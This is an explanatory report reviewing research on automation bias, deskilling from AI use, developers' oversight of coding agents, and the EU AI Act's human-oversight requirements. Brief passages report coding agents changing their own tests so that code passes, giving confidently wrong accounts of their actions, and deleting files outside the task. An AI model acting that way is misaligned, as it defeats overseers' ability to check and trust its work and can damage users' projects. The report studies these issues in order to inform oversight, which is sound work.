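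People also overestimate their performance when the AI does improve it. Koch describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first study, people using a language model scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers on such tests usually overestimate themselves most. With the AI, that pattern weakened or disappeared, which made it harder to tell from people's self-assessments who needed help.

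### Borrowed confidence and self-trust

In most of these experiments, people rated their confidence in answers they had reached with an AI. That confidence can rest on the AI having given the answer or agreed with it, so it can rise while people's trust in their own unaided judgment falls.

A radiologist who copied a program's reading of every scan would be perfectly calibrated if the program were right 95% of the time and she said she was 95% sure of her reports. Yet she might have no confidence in her own ability to spot lesions. Her confidence in the reports would be useless for oversight because it would rest on the program's answers. If she saw a spot that the program hadn't marked, that confidence would give her a reason to ignore it.

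In Li's experiment, participants who received AI advice rated their confidence in their first prediction and then, after seeing the AI's prediction, in their final one. Their average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points for the first prediction and 3.0 points for the final one. The gap was also smaller for final predictions that agreed with the AI (3.3 points) than for those that didn't (6.8 points). Participants seem to have adopted the AI's confidence as well as its answer.

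Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, came closer to testing whether advice changes self-trust. In their first study, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and could ask for a plan written by ChatGPT. They asked for one 81% of the time, and more often when they were less confident. They rated their confidence in their planning before and after planning each event.

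People who declined the advice ended up more confident in themselves than those who asked for it, by about 0.19 standard deviations among people who started with average self-confidence. They may have learned that they could manage alone, or they may have wanted to justify their choice. People who decline help may also differ from those who ask for it in ways that affect their confidence.

The second study removed that choice. Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 146 people to receive advice on the second and third events and 154 to receive none. They conclude that receiving advice raised self-confidence, but in their results it evened out people's self-confidence more than it raised it. Among people who began with average self-confidence, advice made no difference. Those who began one standard deviation below average ended about 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than without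 it, while those who began one standard deviation above average ended about 0.11 lower.

Everyone then planned a fourth event without AI. Before they started, people who had received advice on the two previous events were as confident in themselves as people who had received none. This is the most direct test of whether relying on an AI lowers self-confidence, because people were randomly assigned to get advice or not, and they rated their confidence for a task they were about to do alone. The researchers didn't test whether the boost from declining advice lasts, since nobody in the second study could decline it.

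The next table sets out what each group of researchers measured.

| | Confidence with the AI's help | Confidence in own judgment | Amount of AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chong and colleagues | Not the main measure | Fell when the AI did badly; no test without the AI | 30 puzzles |
| Li and colleagues | Moved close to the AI's | Moved part of the way; without feedback, stayed changed afterwards | 40 predictions |
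| *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* | Much higher than without AI | Not measured after AI use | Up to 6 questions |
| Shaw and Nave | Higher than without AI | One unaided puzzle in the third experiment; no rating from before AI use | Up to 7 puzzles |
| Fernandes and colleagues | People overestimated their scores | Not the main measure | A set of logic problems |
| Colombatto and colleagues, second study | No average change | No change before a later unaided task | 2 plans |

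In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were 82% confident on average when the chatbot was available and 77.5% confident on the one puzzle where it wasn't. This difference fits the unease that some clinicians described when their AI was off. But the experiment didn't measure people's confidence before they had access to the chatbot, so the difference could reflect a loss of self-trust or just the comfort of having help.

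Participants in these experiments used AI only briefly. Li's experiment was meant to take half an hour, and people in Colombatto's second study saw two pieces of advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, a failure of judgment on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a pattern of letting an AI replace one's own judgment over a long time. Either can occur without the other. The erosion argument is about years of work, but these experiments cover only single occasions.

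If Jones is right that self-trust responds slowly to evidence, half an hour with a better adviser should barely affect it, so she would expect the fourth event. But we would also expect it if AI never erodes self-trust. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow people for months, include a comparison group that didn't use AI, and regularly test people's accuracy and confidence without the AI, as well as their willingness to overrule it.

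Long-term use could also make people overconfident if they mistake what they can do with AI for their own ability. Koch describes a field experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of 994 students an AI tutor based on GPT-4. Students with a basic version of the tutor did 48% better in practice sessions but later did 17% worse than other students on a test without it. A student who judged her ability by the practice sessions would have badly overestimated how well she would do alone.

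### Whether confident people check more

The erosion argument assumes that people who trust themselves are better at catching an AI's errors. Colombatto's studies tested something close to this, because the researchers had secretly deleted important steps from the ChatGPT plans that people received as advice. In the first study, the missing step appeared in 30% of the plans people wrote without advice and 15% of those they wrote with advice. In the second, the researchers deleted three steps from each plan, and people included 25% of those steps without advice and 18% with it.

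In the second study, the advice was randomly assigned, so it probably caused people to overlook these steps. Yet they were no less confident in themselves on average, which shows that oversight can get worse without any measurable loss of self-confidence. Like the mammogram readers who missed cancers that the program hadn't marked, they missed what the advice left out, perhaps simply because a long, tidy plan made the task look finished.

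People in the second study who were more confident in their planning included slightly more of the deleted steps, whether or not they had seen the advice. There was no such link in the first study, but so few people included the deleted step that a modest link would have been hard to detect.

A 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues suggests a similar link in the workplace. The 319 respondents had office or professional jobs, used generative AI at least weekly, and together described 936 occasions when they had used it. Koch reports that people who trusted the AI more said they put less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities said they did more to evaluate and steer its output.

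The survey can't show that self-confidence causes people to check. Skilled workers may be more confident because of their skill, and may check more because they know what to look for. People who rate their abilities highly may also rate their diligence highly. And because the workers assessed their own effort, the survey doesn't show how many errors they caught.

Too much self-confidence can also lead to mistakes. In a study of 249 people that Koch cites, those who overestimated their ability tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Such people might report a lot of critical thinking and still make the work worse. To learn whether confident workers are good overseers, researchers have to give them work with known errors and count how many they find.

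## Programmers and accountants who check automated work

Programmers can check an AI's work more easily than most people, because they can run the code and see what it does. But code that runs can still be wrong in ways that only someone who understands it will notice.

### Learning a new tool with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether an AI assistant keeps programmers from gaining that understanding. They ran the trial at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with 52 people, most of them professional or freelance developers. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once.

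Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two programs, one that prints a timer every second while other parts of the program run, and one that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could produce a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding Trio's main ideas.

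The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations. That is about 15 percentage points, rather than the 17 implied by InfoQ's averages. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill that someone checking AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison, and it rests on a few questions answered by 52 people, but it has a plausible explanation. The typical participant without the assistant ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant who had it. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as passing it the result of calling a function instead of the function itself. People who had to fix such a mistake learned something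 the quiz asked about.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
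| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people who asked the AI for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't show that asking good questions prevents harm. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may already have been struggling.

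People with the assistant rated their own learning lower than people without it did, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps. They seem to have partly known what they had missed, unlike many of the overconfident AI users in the puzzle experiments.

The trial covered one library and about an hour, and participants had no job that depended on learning Trio. They also didn't have to catch an AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because they require less of the user. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues whose results are consistent with this. People with coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less well, and they lost most of their advantage when they had to extend it without the agent.

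### Skill that never forms

Shen and Tamkin's participants all started out ignorant of Trio, and the AI group learned less about it. This is different from deskilling because they had no Trio skills to lose.

An engineer will miss a bug whether she has forgotten how to find it or never learned. The difference matters more for recognizing that she lacks the skill and correcting that. Someone who has lost a skill can compare her work with what she used to do and may recover the skill with practice, while someone who never had it may not know what competent work looks like. Programmers are unusually likely to have never learned a skill they need, because new libraries keep appearing and even veterans are often beginners.

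AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying scored higher on a later test without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They didn't rate their own knowledge any higher, however. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.27 standard deviations in a trial by Contractor and Reyes, which appears to be the same one. Students who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. As in the Trio trial, though, students chose how to use the assistant.

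The instructions may explain much of the disagreement. The students had a session set aside for learning, while Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could. Work with deadlines is more like the programmers' situation.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice and contest site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI use, from 2018 to 2025. The paper links a pattern in users' practice records to AI use. Users who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly, except for the elite who had qualified for contests that ban AI. The paper suggests that AI added to practice for the elite but replaced it for the others. That fits the experiments, but these are correlations, and people who were improving slowly for other reasons may have turned to AI.

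### Giving up sooner

A few minutes of AI help can also change how hard people try afterwards. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Two used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and one used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American university entrance test.

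Roughly half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading questions, they lost access to the assistant, and all participants did three more on their own. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

| Last three problems, without AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Solved by people who had just had AI | Difference in standard deviations | Skipped (never had AI / just had AI) |
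| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 0.45 | 11% / 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 0.20 | 7% / 10% (could be chance) |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 0.42 | 1% / 8% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that minimum by copying its answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment screened people with a test before the AI appeared. That removed similar shares of both groups, and the effect was less than half the size.

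In each experiment, the rise in skipping was about half as large as the fall in solved problems, so skipping can account for at most about half of the loss, and the rest came from wrong answers. Some wrong answers may also reflect less effort, and some may reflect less practice, since people without AI had worked through all the earlier problems themselves.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had it. The few who ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring an assistant shouldn't make anyone better than never having one, so these people were probably more capable or more motivated to begin with. Those who asked for answers may have been less capable or less motivated.

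Liu and colleagues propose two mechanisms. Once people have seen AI finish tasks in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder, which makes the AI more attractive next time. People who don't struggle through problems also don't learn what they can do by themselves. If they are right, relying on AI could weaken self-trust even when the AI is excellent. But the experiments tested neither mechanism, and participants did not rate their confidence. Participants were also tested only minutes after losing access to the AI, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

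Persistence matters in oversight because people often search for a fault for a long time without finding one. Overseers have a reason to keep going that these participants lacked, since the participants earned the same whether they tried or not.

### Accountants without their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company that unintentionally ran a much longer version of this experiment. Its accountants used a program to manage depreciation, the share of an asset's cost that a company counts as an expense each year. Finnish companies can report different depreciation in their accounts and their tax returns, and someone has to keep the two consistent. The accountants entered the facts about each asset, and the program did the calculations and filled in the tax forms.

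In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left most of this work to people. The accountants had used the old program for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, or for seven years according to a later paper on the same company, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). After the change, they found several times that they didn't know how to calculate or report depreciation. Depreciation is notoriously complicated in Finland, but an expert told the researchers that every accountant should in principle be able to handle it.

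The program was so good that nobody had noticed the loss. The tax office and the auditors didn't complain about its reports. When an official asked about an unusual case, the explanation was usually in the program's output. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed, so the accountants got little out of training on new rules. A built-in guide explained the reasoning behind each step, but they seldom opened it. One accountant told the researchers that you could trust the program "even though you would not always understand everything." Because the program produced the accounts and the explanations, correct accounts and satisfied officials were no longer evidence that the accountants themselves were competent.

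The switch also exposed a gap in the accountants' knowledge that was worse than rusty skills. Beforehand, they had asked for features they wanted in the new system, but they couldn't list everything the old one did. The company left out a function that people had described as a "luxury feature", which allocated the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. Nobody made the allocations after that, and the accountants discovered this only after a year or more, when the balance sheets didn't match. Unlike a radiologist, who knows that an unmarked scan may contain a tumour, these accountants didn't know there was anything to look for.

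The accountants' confidence seems to have dropped to match their skill only after the program was gone. They had felt relaxed while it was running, but afterwards one experienced accountant described "feeling uncertain regarding how one should carry out the task". That judgment was accurate, but it would have been more useful earlier.

They did recover. They studied the regulations, copied the old program's forms into spreadsheets, compared their results with past ones, wrote manuals, took courses and paid the vendor for help with hard cases. Their manager disliked the change but thought staff had become better at noticing when a number made no sense.

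The evidence is thin in places. The 2018 account of the loss rests on three people who had used both systems, and one of them had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose. Nobody tested the accountants before or after. They also resented the extra work, so they had a reason to stress its difficulty, and some of the rules they didn't know may have changed while the program was in use. Still, missing allocations are stronger evidence than a feeling of being out of practice. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* concludes that neither workers nor managers may be aware of such erosion, so surveys of how people feel about their skills could easily miss it.

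### Overseeing a coding agent

The accountants' program followed fixed rules. Coding agents, which edit files and run programs on their own, have to interpret vague requests and can interpret the same one differently each time. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers about overseeing such agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most of the developers had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

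Much of their oversight happened before the agent wrote anything. They gave it standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, broke large jobs into small ones and worked out a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, but they reviewed the code afterwards, some of them strictly. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on his knowing exactly how the code worked.

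Others used shortcuts. Several assumed the agent would follow its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. When they knew little about a language or library, they tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month before. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit", but he admitted that he wasn't qualified to judge Go code.

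The same interviews contain reasons to distrust these shortcuts. One developer said that an agent will make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Checking the plan would miss this. Another said that an agent's explanation of its own actions is wrong about 10% of the time, but stated as confidently as usual.

Mitchell and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence that the ability to oversee AI is declining. The interviews can't show a decline, because they took place only once and didn't record how carefully the same people had checked code before. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to review, and volume alone could explain them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At an assumed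 400 lines an hour, reading 20,000 lines would take 50 hours, so even a developer who had lost no skill or confidence would have to skip some of the code.

Unfamiliar code takes more work to check. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent a long time changing a font size because they hadn't written the code. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code.

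### What Anthropic's engineers say

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from an estimated 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work and that the remaining work needed their involvement or checking.

The company's usage records show that people stepped in less often between February and August 2025. The longest run of actions its coding agent took without human input rose on average from about 10 to 21, and the number of messages a person sent per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Models have improved since, so people may delegate more now.

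Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that may fade as people use Claude. One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to code alone. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Some engineers occasionally do a task by hand to maintain their skills, even when they know Claude could do it.

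Others disagreed. Some said that Claude had helped them learn faster, or that they had lost only minor skills such as making charts. One admitted that his skills were fading but thought he could regain them if he needed to. The accountants' experience gives him some support, though they discovered what they had to relearn only after a visible breakdown. Another engineer objected that worrying about getting rusty assumes that coding will go back to how it was before AI. That is a good reply if the worry is about writing code by hand, but someone who checks code needs to understand it however it was written.

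The survey measured opinions rather than ability. Employees answered under their own names about their employer's product, and people with strong views were probably more likely to respond.

None of these sources measured whether programmers trust themselves enough to overrule an agent. Programmers may need less self-trust than radiologists do, because rejecting an agent's code usually means typing another request, and running the code can show whether the rejection was right. This advantage shrinks in unfamiliar work, because a developer who has never used a library, for example, has no judgment of her own to compare with the agent's.

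### Errors that tests and proofs leave to people

If people can't read all the code, tools might be able to check it instead. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input, and a computer can check each step of the proof. Simpler tools scan the code for mismatched data types or suspicious patterns.

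One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed argued that nobody needs to look at the code at all if people take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture everything the designer wants. When requirements change, people would update the tests and the AI would write the program again.

Such tools could more than make up for weaker reviewers. If a program has 100 errors and a skilled reviewer without tests finds 60, 40 remain. If tests find 80 first, a reviewer who finds only a quarter of the other 20 leaves 15. Fatigue also doesn't affect tests, and a developer who hesitates to reject an agent's work on a hunch can easily reject it when a test fails. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment.

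The errors that remain are mostly about what the program should do. Suppose an agent writes a depreciation program, and a test confirms that a €10,000 machine written off evenly over five years depreciates by €2,000 a year. The program could still mishandle a machine that the company sells after three years. A proof could rule out classes of mistake, for example by showing that no asset is ever written down by more than its cost. But if the specification omits the allocation that the Finnish accountants missed, a program without it will still pass every test and proof.

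When an agent writes its own tests, it can build the same misunderstanding of a request into both the program and the test, so the test won't catch the error, just as a second reader can't catch errors they share with the first. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* also warns that agents may change their own tests, so a program may pass only because the agent changed the test. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a study of what practitioners have written about their methods, the programmer Ronacher lets agents write code but finds their tests lacking. Another practitioner agrees that AI writes poor tests but still finds them helpful, since people often don't write any.

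Some requirements are also hard to state precisely enough for a tool to check, such as whether colleagues will be able to maintain the code. An agent can also do damage outside the program it is writing, such as deleting files, even if that program passes every test. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do.

Better tools therefore shift human judgment from reading code to deciding what the code has to do and whether the tests cover it. This saves much reading but requires knowledge of the work itself. The Finnish accountants could not have written a complete specification for their new system, because they didn't know that the allocations were part of the job.

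## Laws that require a human able to overrule the AI

Most employers can decide how closely their staff check a coding agent. The European Union is limiting that freedom for AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires these "high-risk" systems to have human overseers who can overrule them.

The Act's high-risk category covers products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and their safety components. It also covers uses in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A program that marks mammograms would normally be high-risk, while most coding assistants and accounting programs would not. Aviation has its own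 legislation.

### What overseers must be able to do

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, has the first set of duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
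- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system, to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

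These duties match the four things that oversight depends on very unevenly.

| | What the Act provides | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided skill | The deployer must choose competent people | How well they must do the task without the AI, and whether they still can after years of using it |
| Self-confidence | Nothing | Whether they trust their own judgment enough to act on it |
| Calibration | Information about the system's limits and a warning about automation bias | How accurate the overseers are, and when they should doubt themselves |
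| Readiness to override | The authority and the technical means | Whether they will use them |

The gap in skill is easy to overlook because the Act covers understanding the system at such length. A radiologist could know exactly which kinds of tumour her program tends to miss and still be unable to spot them herself. While the EU was drafting the law, the European Parliament warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier). The final Act kept the term "automation bias" but dropped this explanation of it.

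Neither article requires anyone to measure an overseer's competence, at the start or later, whereas airline pilots take regular simulator checks. Deployers must monitor the AI system but not the person overseeing it. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which might show how often people overrode it. But a radiologist who never overrides an AI system could be agreeing with good advice or not checking the scans, and six months is too short to tell which, since it took two years in the MASAI trial to count the cancers that screening had missed.

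In practice, companies may have little proof that their human overseers are competent. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each of two officers wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. Only 9% of false matches get past both if their errors are independent, but 30% do if the same lookalikes fool both officers. The rule also requires less self-trust than most oversight does, because one doubtful officer can block a match without persuading the other.

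The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is wide because police and border agencies are probably among the most likely users of such systems.

### When the duties start

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

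Many systems will be exempt for longer. A company that has lawfully put even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A mammography program that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay in use for years outside Article 14, while the radiologists who work with it lose practice. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people equally well. In those cases it can limit specific requirements of the Act, potentially including the one on oversight.

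The one related duty already in force became weaker in July 2026. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to support it, and don't have to "guarantee any specific level". Legislators gave the burden on small companies as one reason. The change may matter little for oversight, since the doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite such training.

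### Proving that someone over-relied

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt it will be easy to enforce. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls explicitly on the provider, which controls the screen layout and the instructions. But the deployer controls many of the causes of that bias, such as workload, training and what people have to answer for. A provider might also treat a warning in the manual as enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they think providers should have to find out whether their measures work, and deployers should share the duty where they control the causes.

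An investigator would still have to show that automation bias had occurred, which is rarely possible from a single bad decision. The British mammogram readers, for example, typically missed 29% of a set of cancers without AI and 61% of the same cancers when the program failed to mark them. If everyone who missed a cancer alone would also have missed it with the program, the program accounts for 32 of every 61 misses. Even with an effect that large, an investigator could say only that the program was slightly more likely than not to have caused any one miss. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs that an overseer had barely glanced at each case.

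In other tasks, nobody can say for certain what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on hiring. A provider states that its system will select women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. From ten men and ten women, the system picks four men and three women for interview, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. An overseer who lets this stand may have over-relied on the system, or may have reasonably concluded that a difference of one person in a group this small isn't unfair. EU discrimination law doesn't settle the question with a fixed percentage.

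The Act names automation bias but not the opposite error of rejecting good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may respond by designing systems that encourage people to override too much. They suggest that legislators might accept some extra human error to keep people in charge. But some of that error would harm the people affected by the decisions, since an overseer who overrides too often can do worse than one who accepts every answer.

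### Green's case against human oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) raises a more basic objection. Green concludes that most research on how people work with algorithms suggests they can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. He surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. The documents include the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a Canadian requirement that a human make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI.

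He thinks this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. An agency that wants to use a faulty or biased algorithm, for example to advise judges on whom to release before trial, can point to the human who makes the final decision. The requirement reassures the public without fixing the algorithm's faults. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the frontline official who approved the output.

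The mammography evidence supports the first part of this argument, with a qualification. The British readers caught well under half of the cancers their program missed. That is far too few for a hospital to treat them as a reliable safeguard, but the program alone would have caught none of them.

The second part is harder to establish, because a survey of policies can't show what agencies would have done without them. It is most convincing where the law makes oversight a condition of using the algorithm. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions get "meaningful human review". If that review catches few errors, the law permits these uses because of a safeguard that barely works. This objection applies less to Article 14, which treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after providers have met the Act's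 other requirements, such as those on documentation and record-keeping.

Green proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision before they use it. They would need evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions, and the public would have to review and approve the justification. Under his proposal, an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy would be unacceptable even with human oversight.

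This would fill a gap in the Act by requiring evidence about the overseers. But if reliance reduces skill or self-trust, that evidence goes out of date. Caseworkers who had always judged applications themselves might catch most of an algorithm's errors in the trial before approval, and far fewer after using it for five years. Approval would have to expire, and the agency would have to test its staff again to renew it.

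### Repairing oversight

Other researchers think oversight fails because organisations design it badly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree with Green that having a human present can create an illusion of control, especially if that person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to do so. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so they wouldn't count a named overseer who changes nothing as effective.

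Their framework divides oversight into three layers. If a hospital uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist corrects individual results as they come in. A safety officer watches for patterns across many patients, such as a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy, and can have the system retrained or restricted. A compliance officer enforces the legal and contractual requirements. The radiologist needs less self-trust under this arrangement because she can pass a doubt on. The arrangement also brings the framework closer to Green's narrow definition of human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a result.

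Gaube and colleagues also set out what each overseer needs. To notice a problem, people must have the relevant information, detect the problem and interpret it correctly. To act on it, they need authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible in the time available and have acceptable drawbacks. Article 14 does not cover willingness, which includes how much risk people tolerate and how responsible they feel. Willingness is close to readiness to override, but the framework does not treat people's confidence in their own judgment as a separate factor.

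A template based on the framework was tried out in four areas: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people had formal responsibility for oversight and that each might leave the job to the other. The two officers who have to confirm a face match could do the same. The exercise shows that the template helps organisations find weaknesses on paper, but the exercise didn't test whether overseers then caught more errors.

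Gaube and colleagues concede that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. They call this a central dilemma and cite the Polish endoscopists and the Finnish accountants. They propose investing deliberately in training and in maintaining skills over the long term, but they don't specify how much practice would be enough. They also leave open what should happen where effective oversight is impossible, whereas Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision.

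### Failing to look and failing to act

How much an overseer is to blame for missing an error may depend on what she knew. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two forms of the bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system without consulting available evidence that contradicts it, as when a radiologist doesn't search a scan because the program drew no box on it. In strong automation bias, she considers that evidence and follows the system anyway, as when the radiologist sees a suspicious spot but dismisses it because the program didn't mark it.

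Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence, because the person ought to have looked. They call the strong form deference, and object to it because the hospital keeps a human in the process to judge each case on its merits. A radiologist who saw evidence of cancer but deferred to the program only because it is usually right has not done that. This is a moral distinction, and a court might not follow it. The test in negligence law is generally whether a reasonable professional would have acted the same way, and having seen the evidence would hardly help the radiologist's defence.

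The strong form certainly seems to occur. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingbeil and others in which people played a game where they had to decide whether to trust a partner. Of those who thought the partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

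A study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues shows why the strong form is harder to condemn. Twenty-eight experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 cases, they replaced their own estimate with a conflicting one from the AI. This made the result worse 38 times and better 29 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 harmful switches as automation bias, but the pathologists did the same thing in all 67 cases and couldn't know whether each switch would help. When the radiologist in the earlier example feels unsure, deferring is sensible, even if it leads to an error.

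Jovchevski and colleagues reply that low confidence doesn't always excuse deferring to the AI. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The AI rates the applicant as high-risk, and the officer accepts this because the system has a good record, though he knows that its data include too few people with such incomes. He does seem to be at fault, but for ignoring a specific reason to distrust the system, so he would be just as much at fault if the applicant later defaulted. A fair test of overseers would therefore be based on the reasons they had at the time, not on whether the AI turned out to be wrong.

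Lost skill makes blame harder to assign. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as available if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise it without unreasonable effort. A radiologist who can no longer see faint lesions would fail by this standard however carefully she looked. But if her hospital had her read every scan with AI for ten years and never checked how she did without it, much of the blame seems to belong to the hospital.

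### Blame for overriding and for going along

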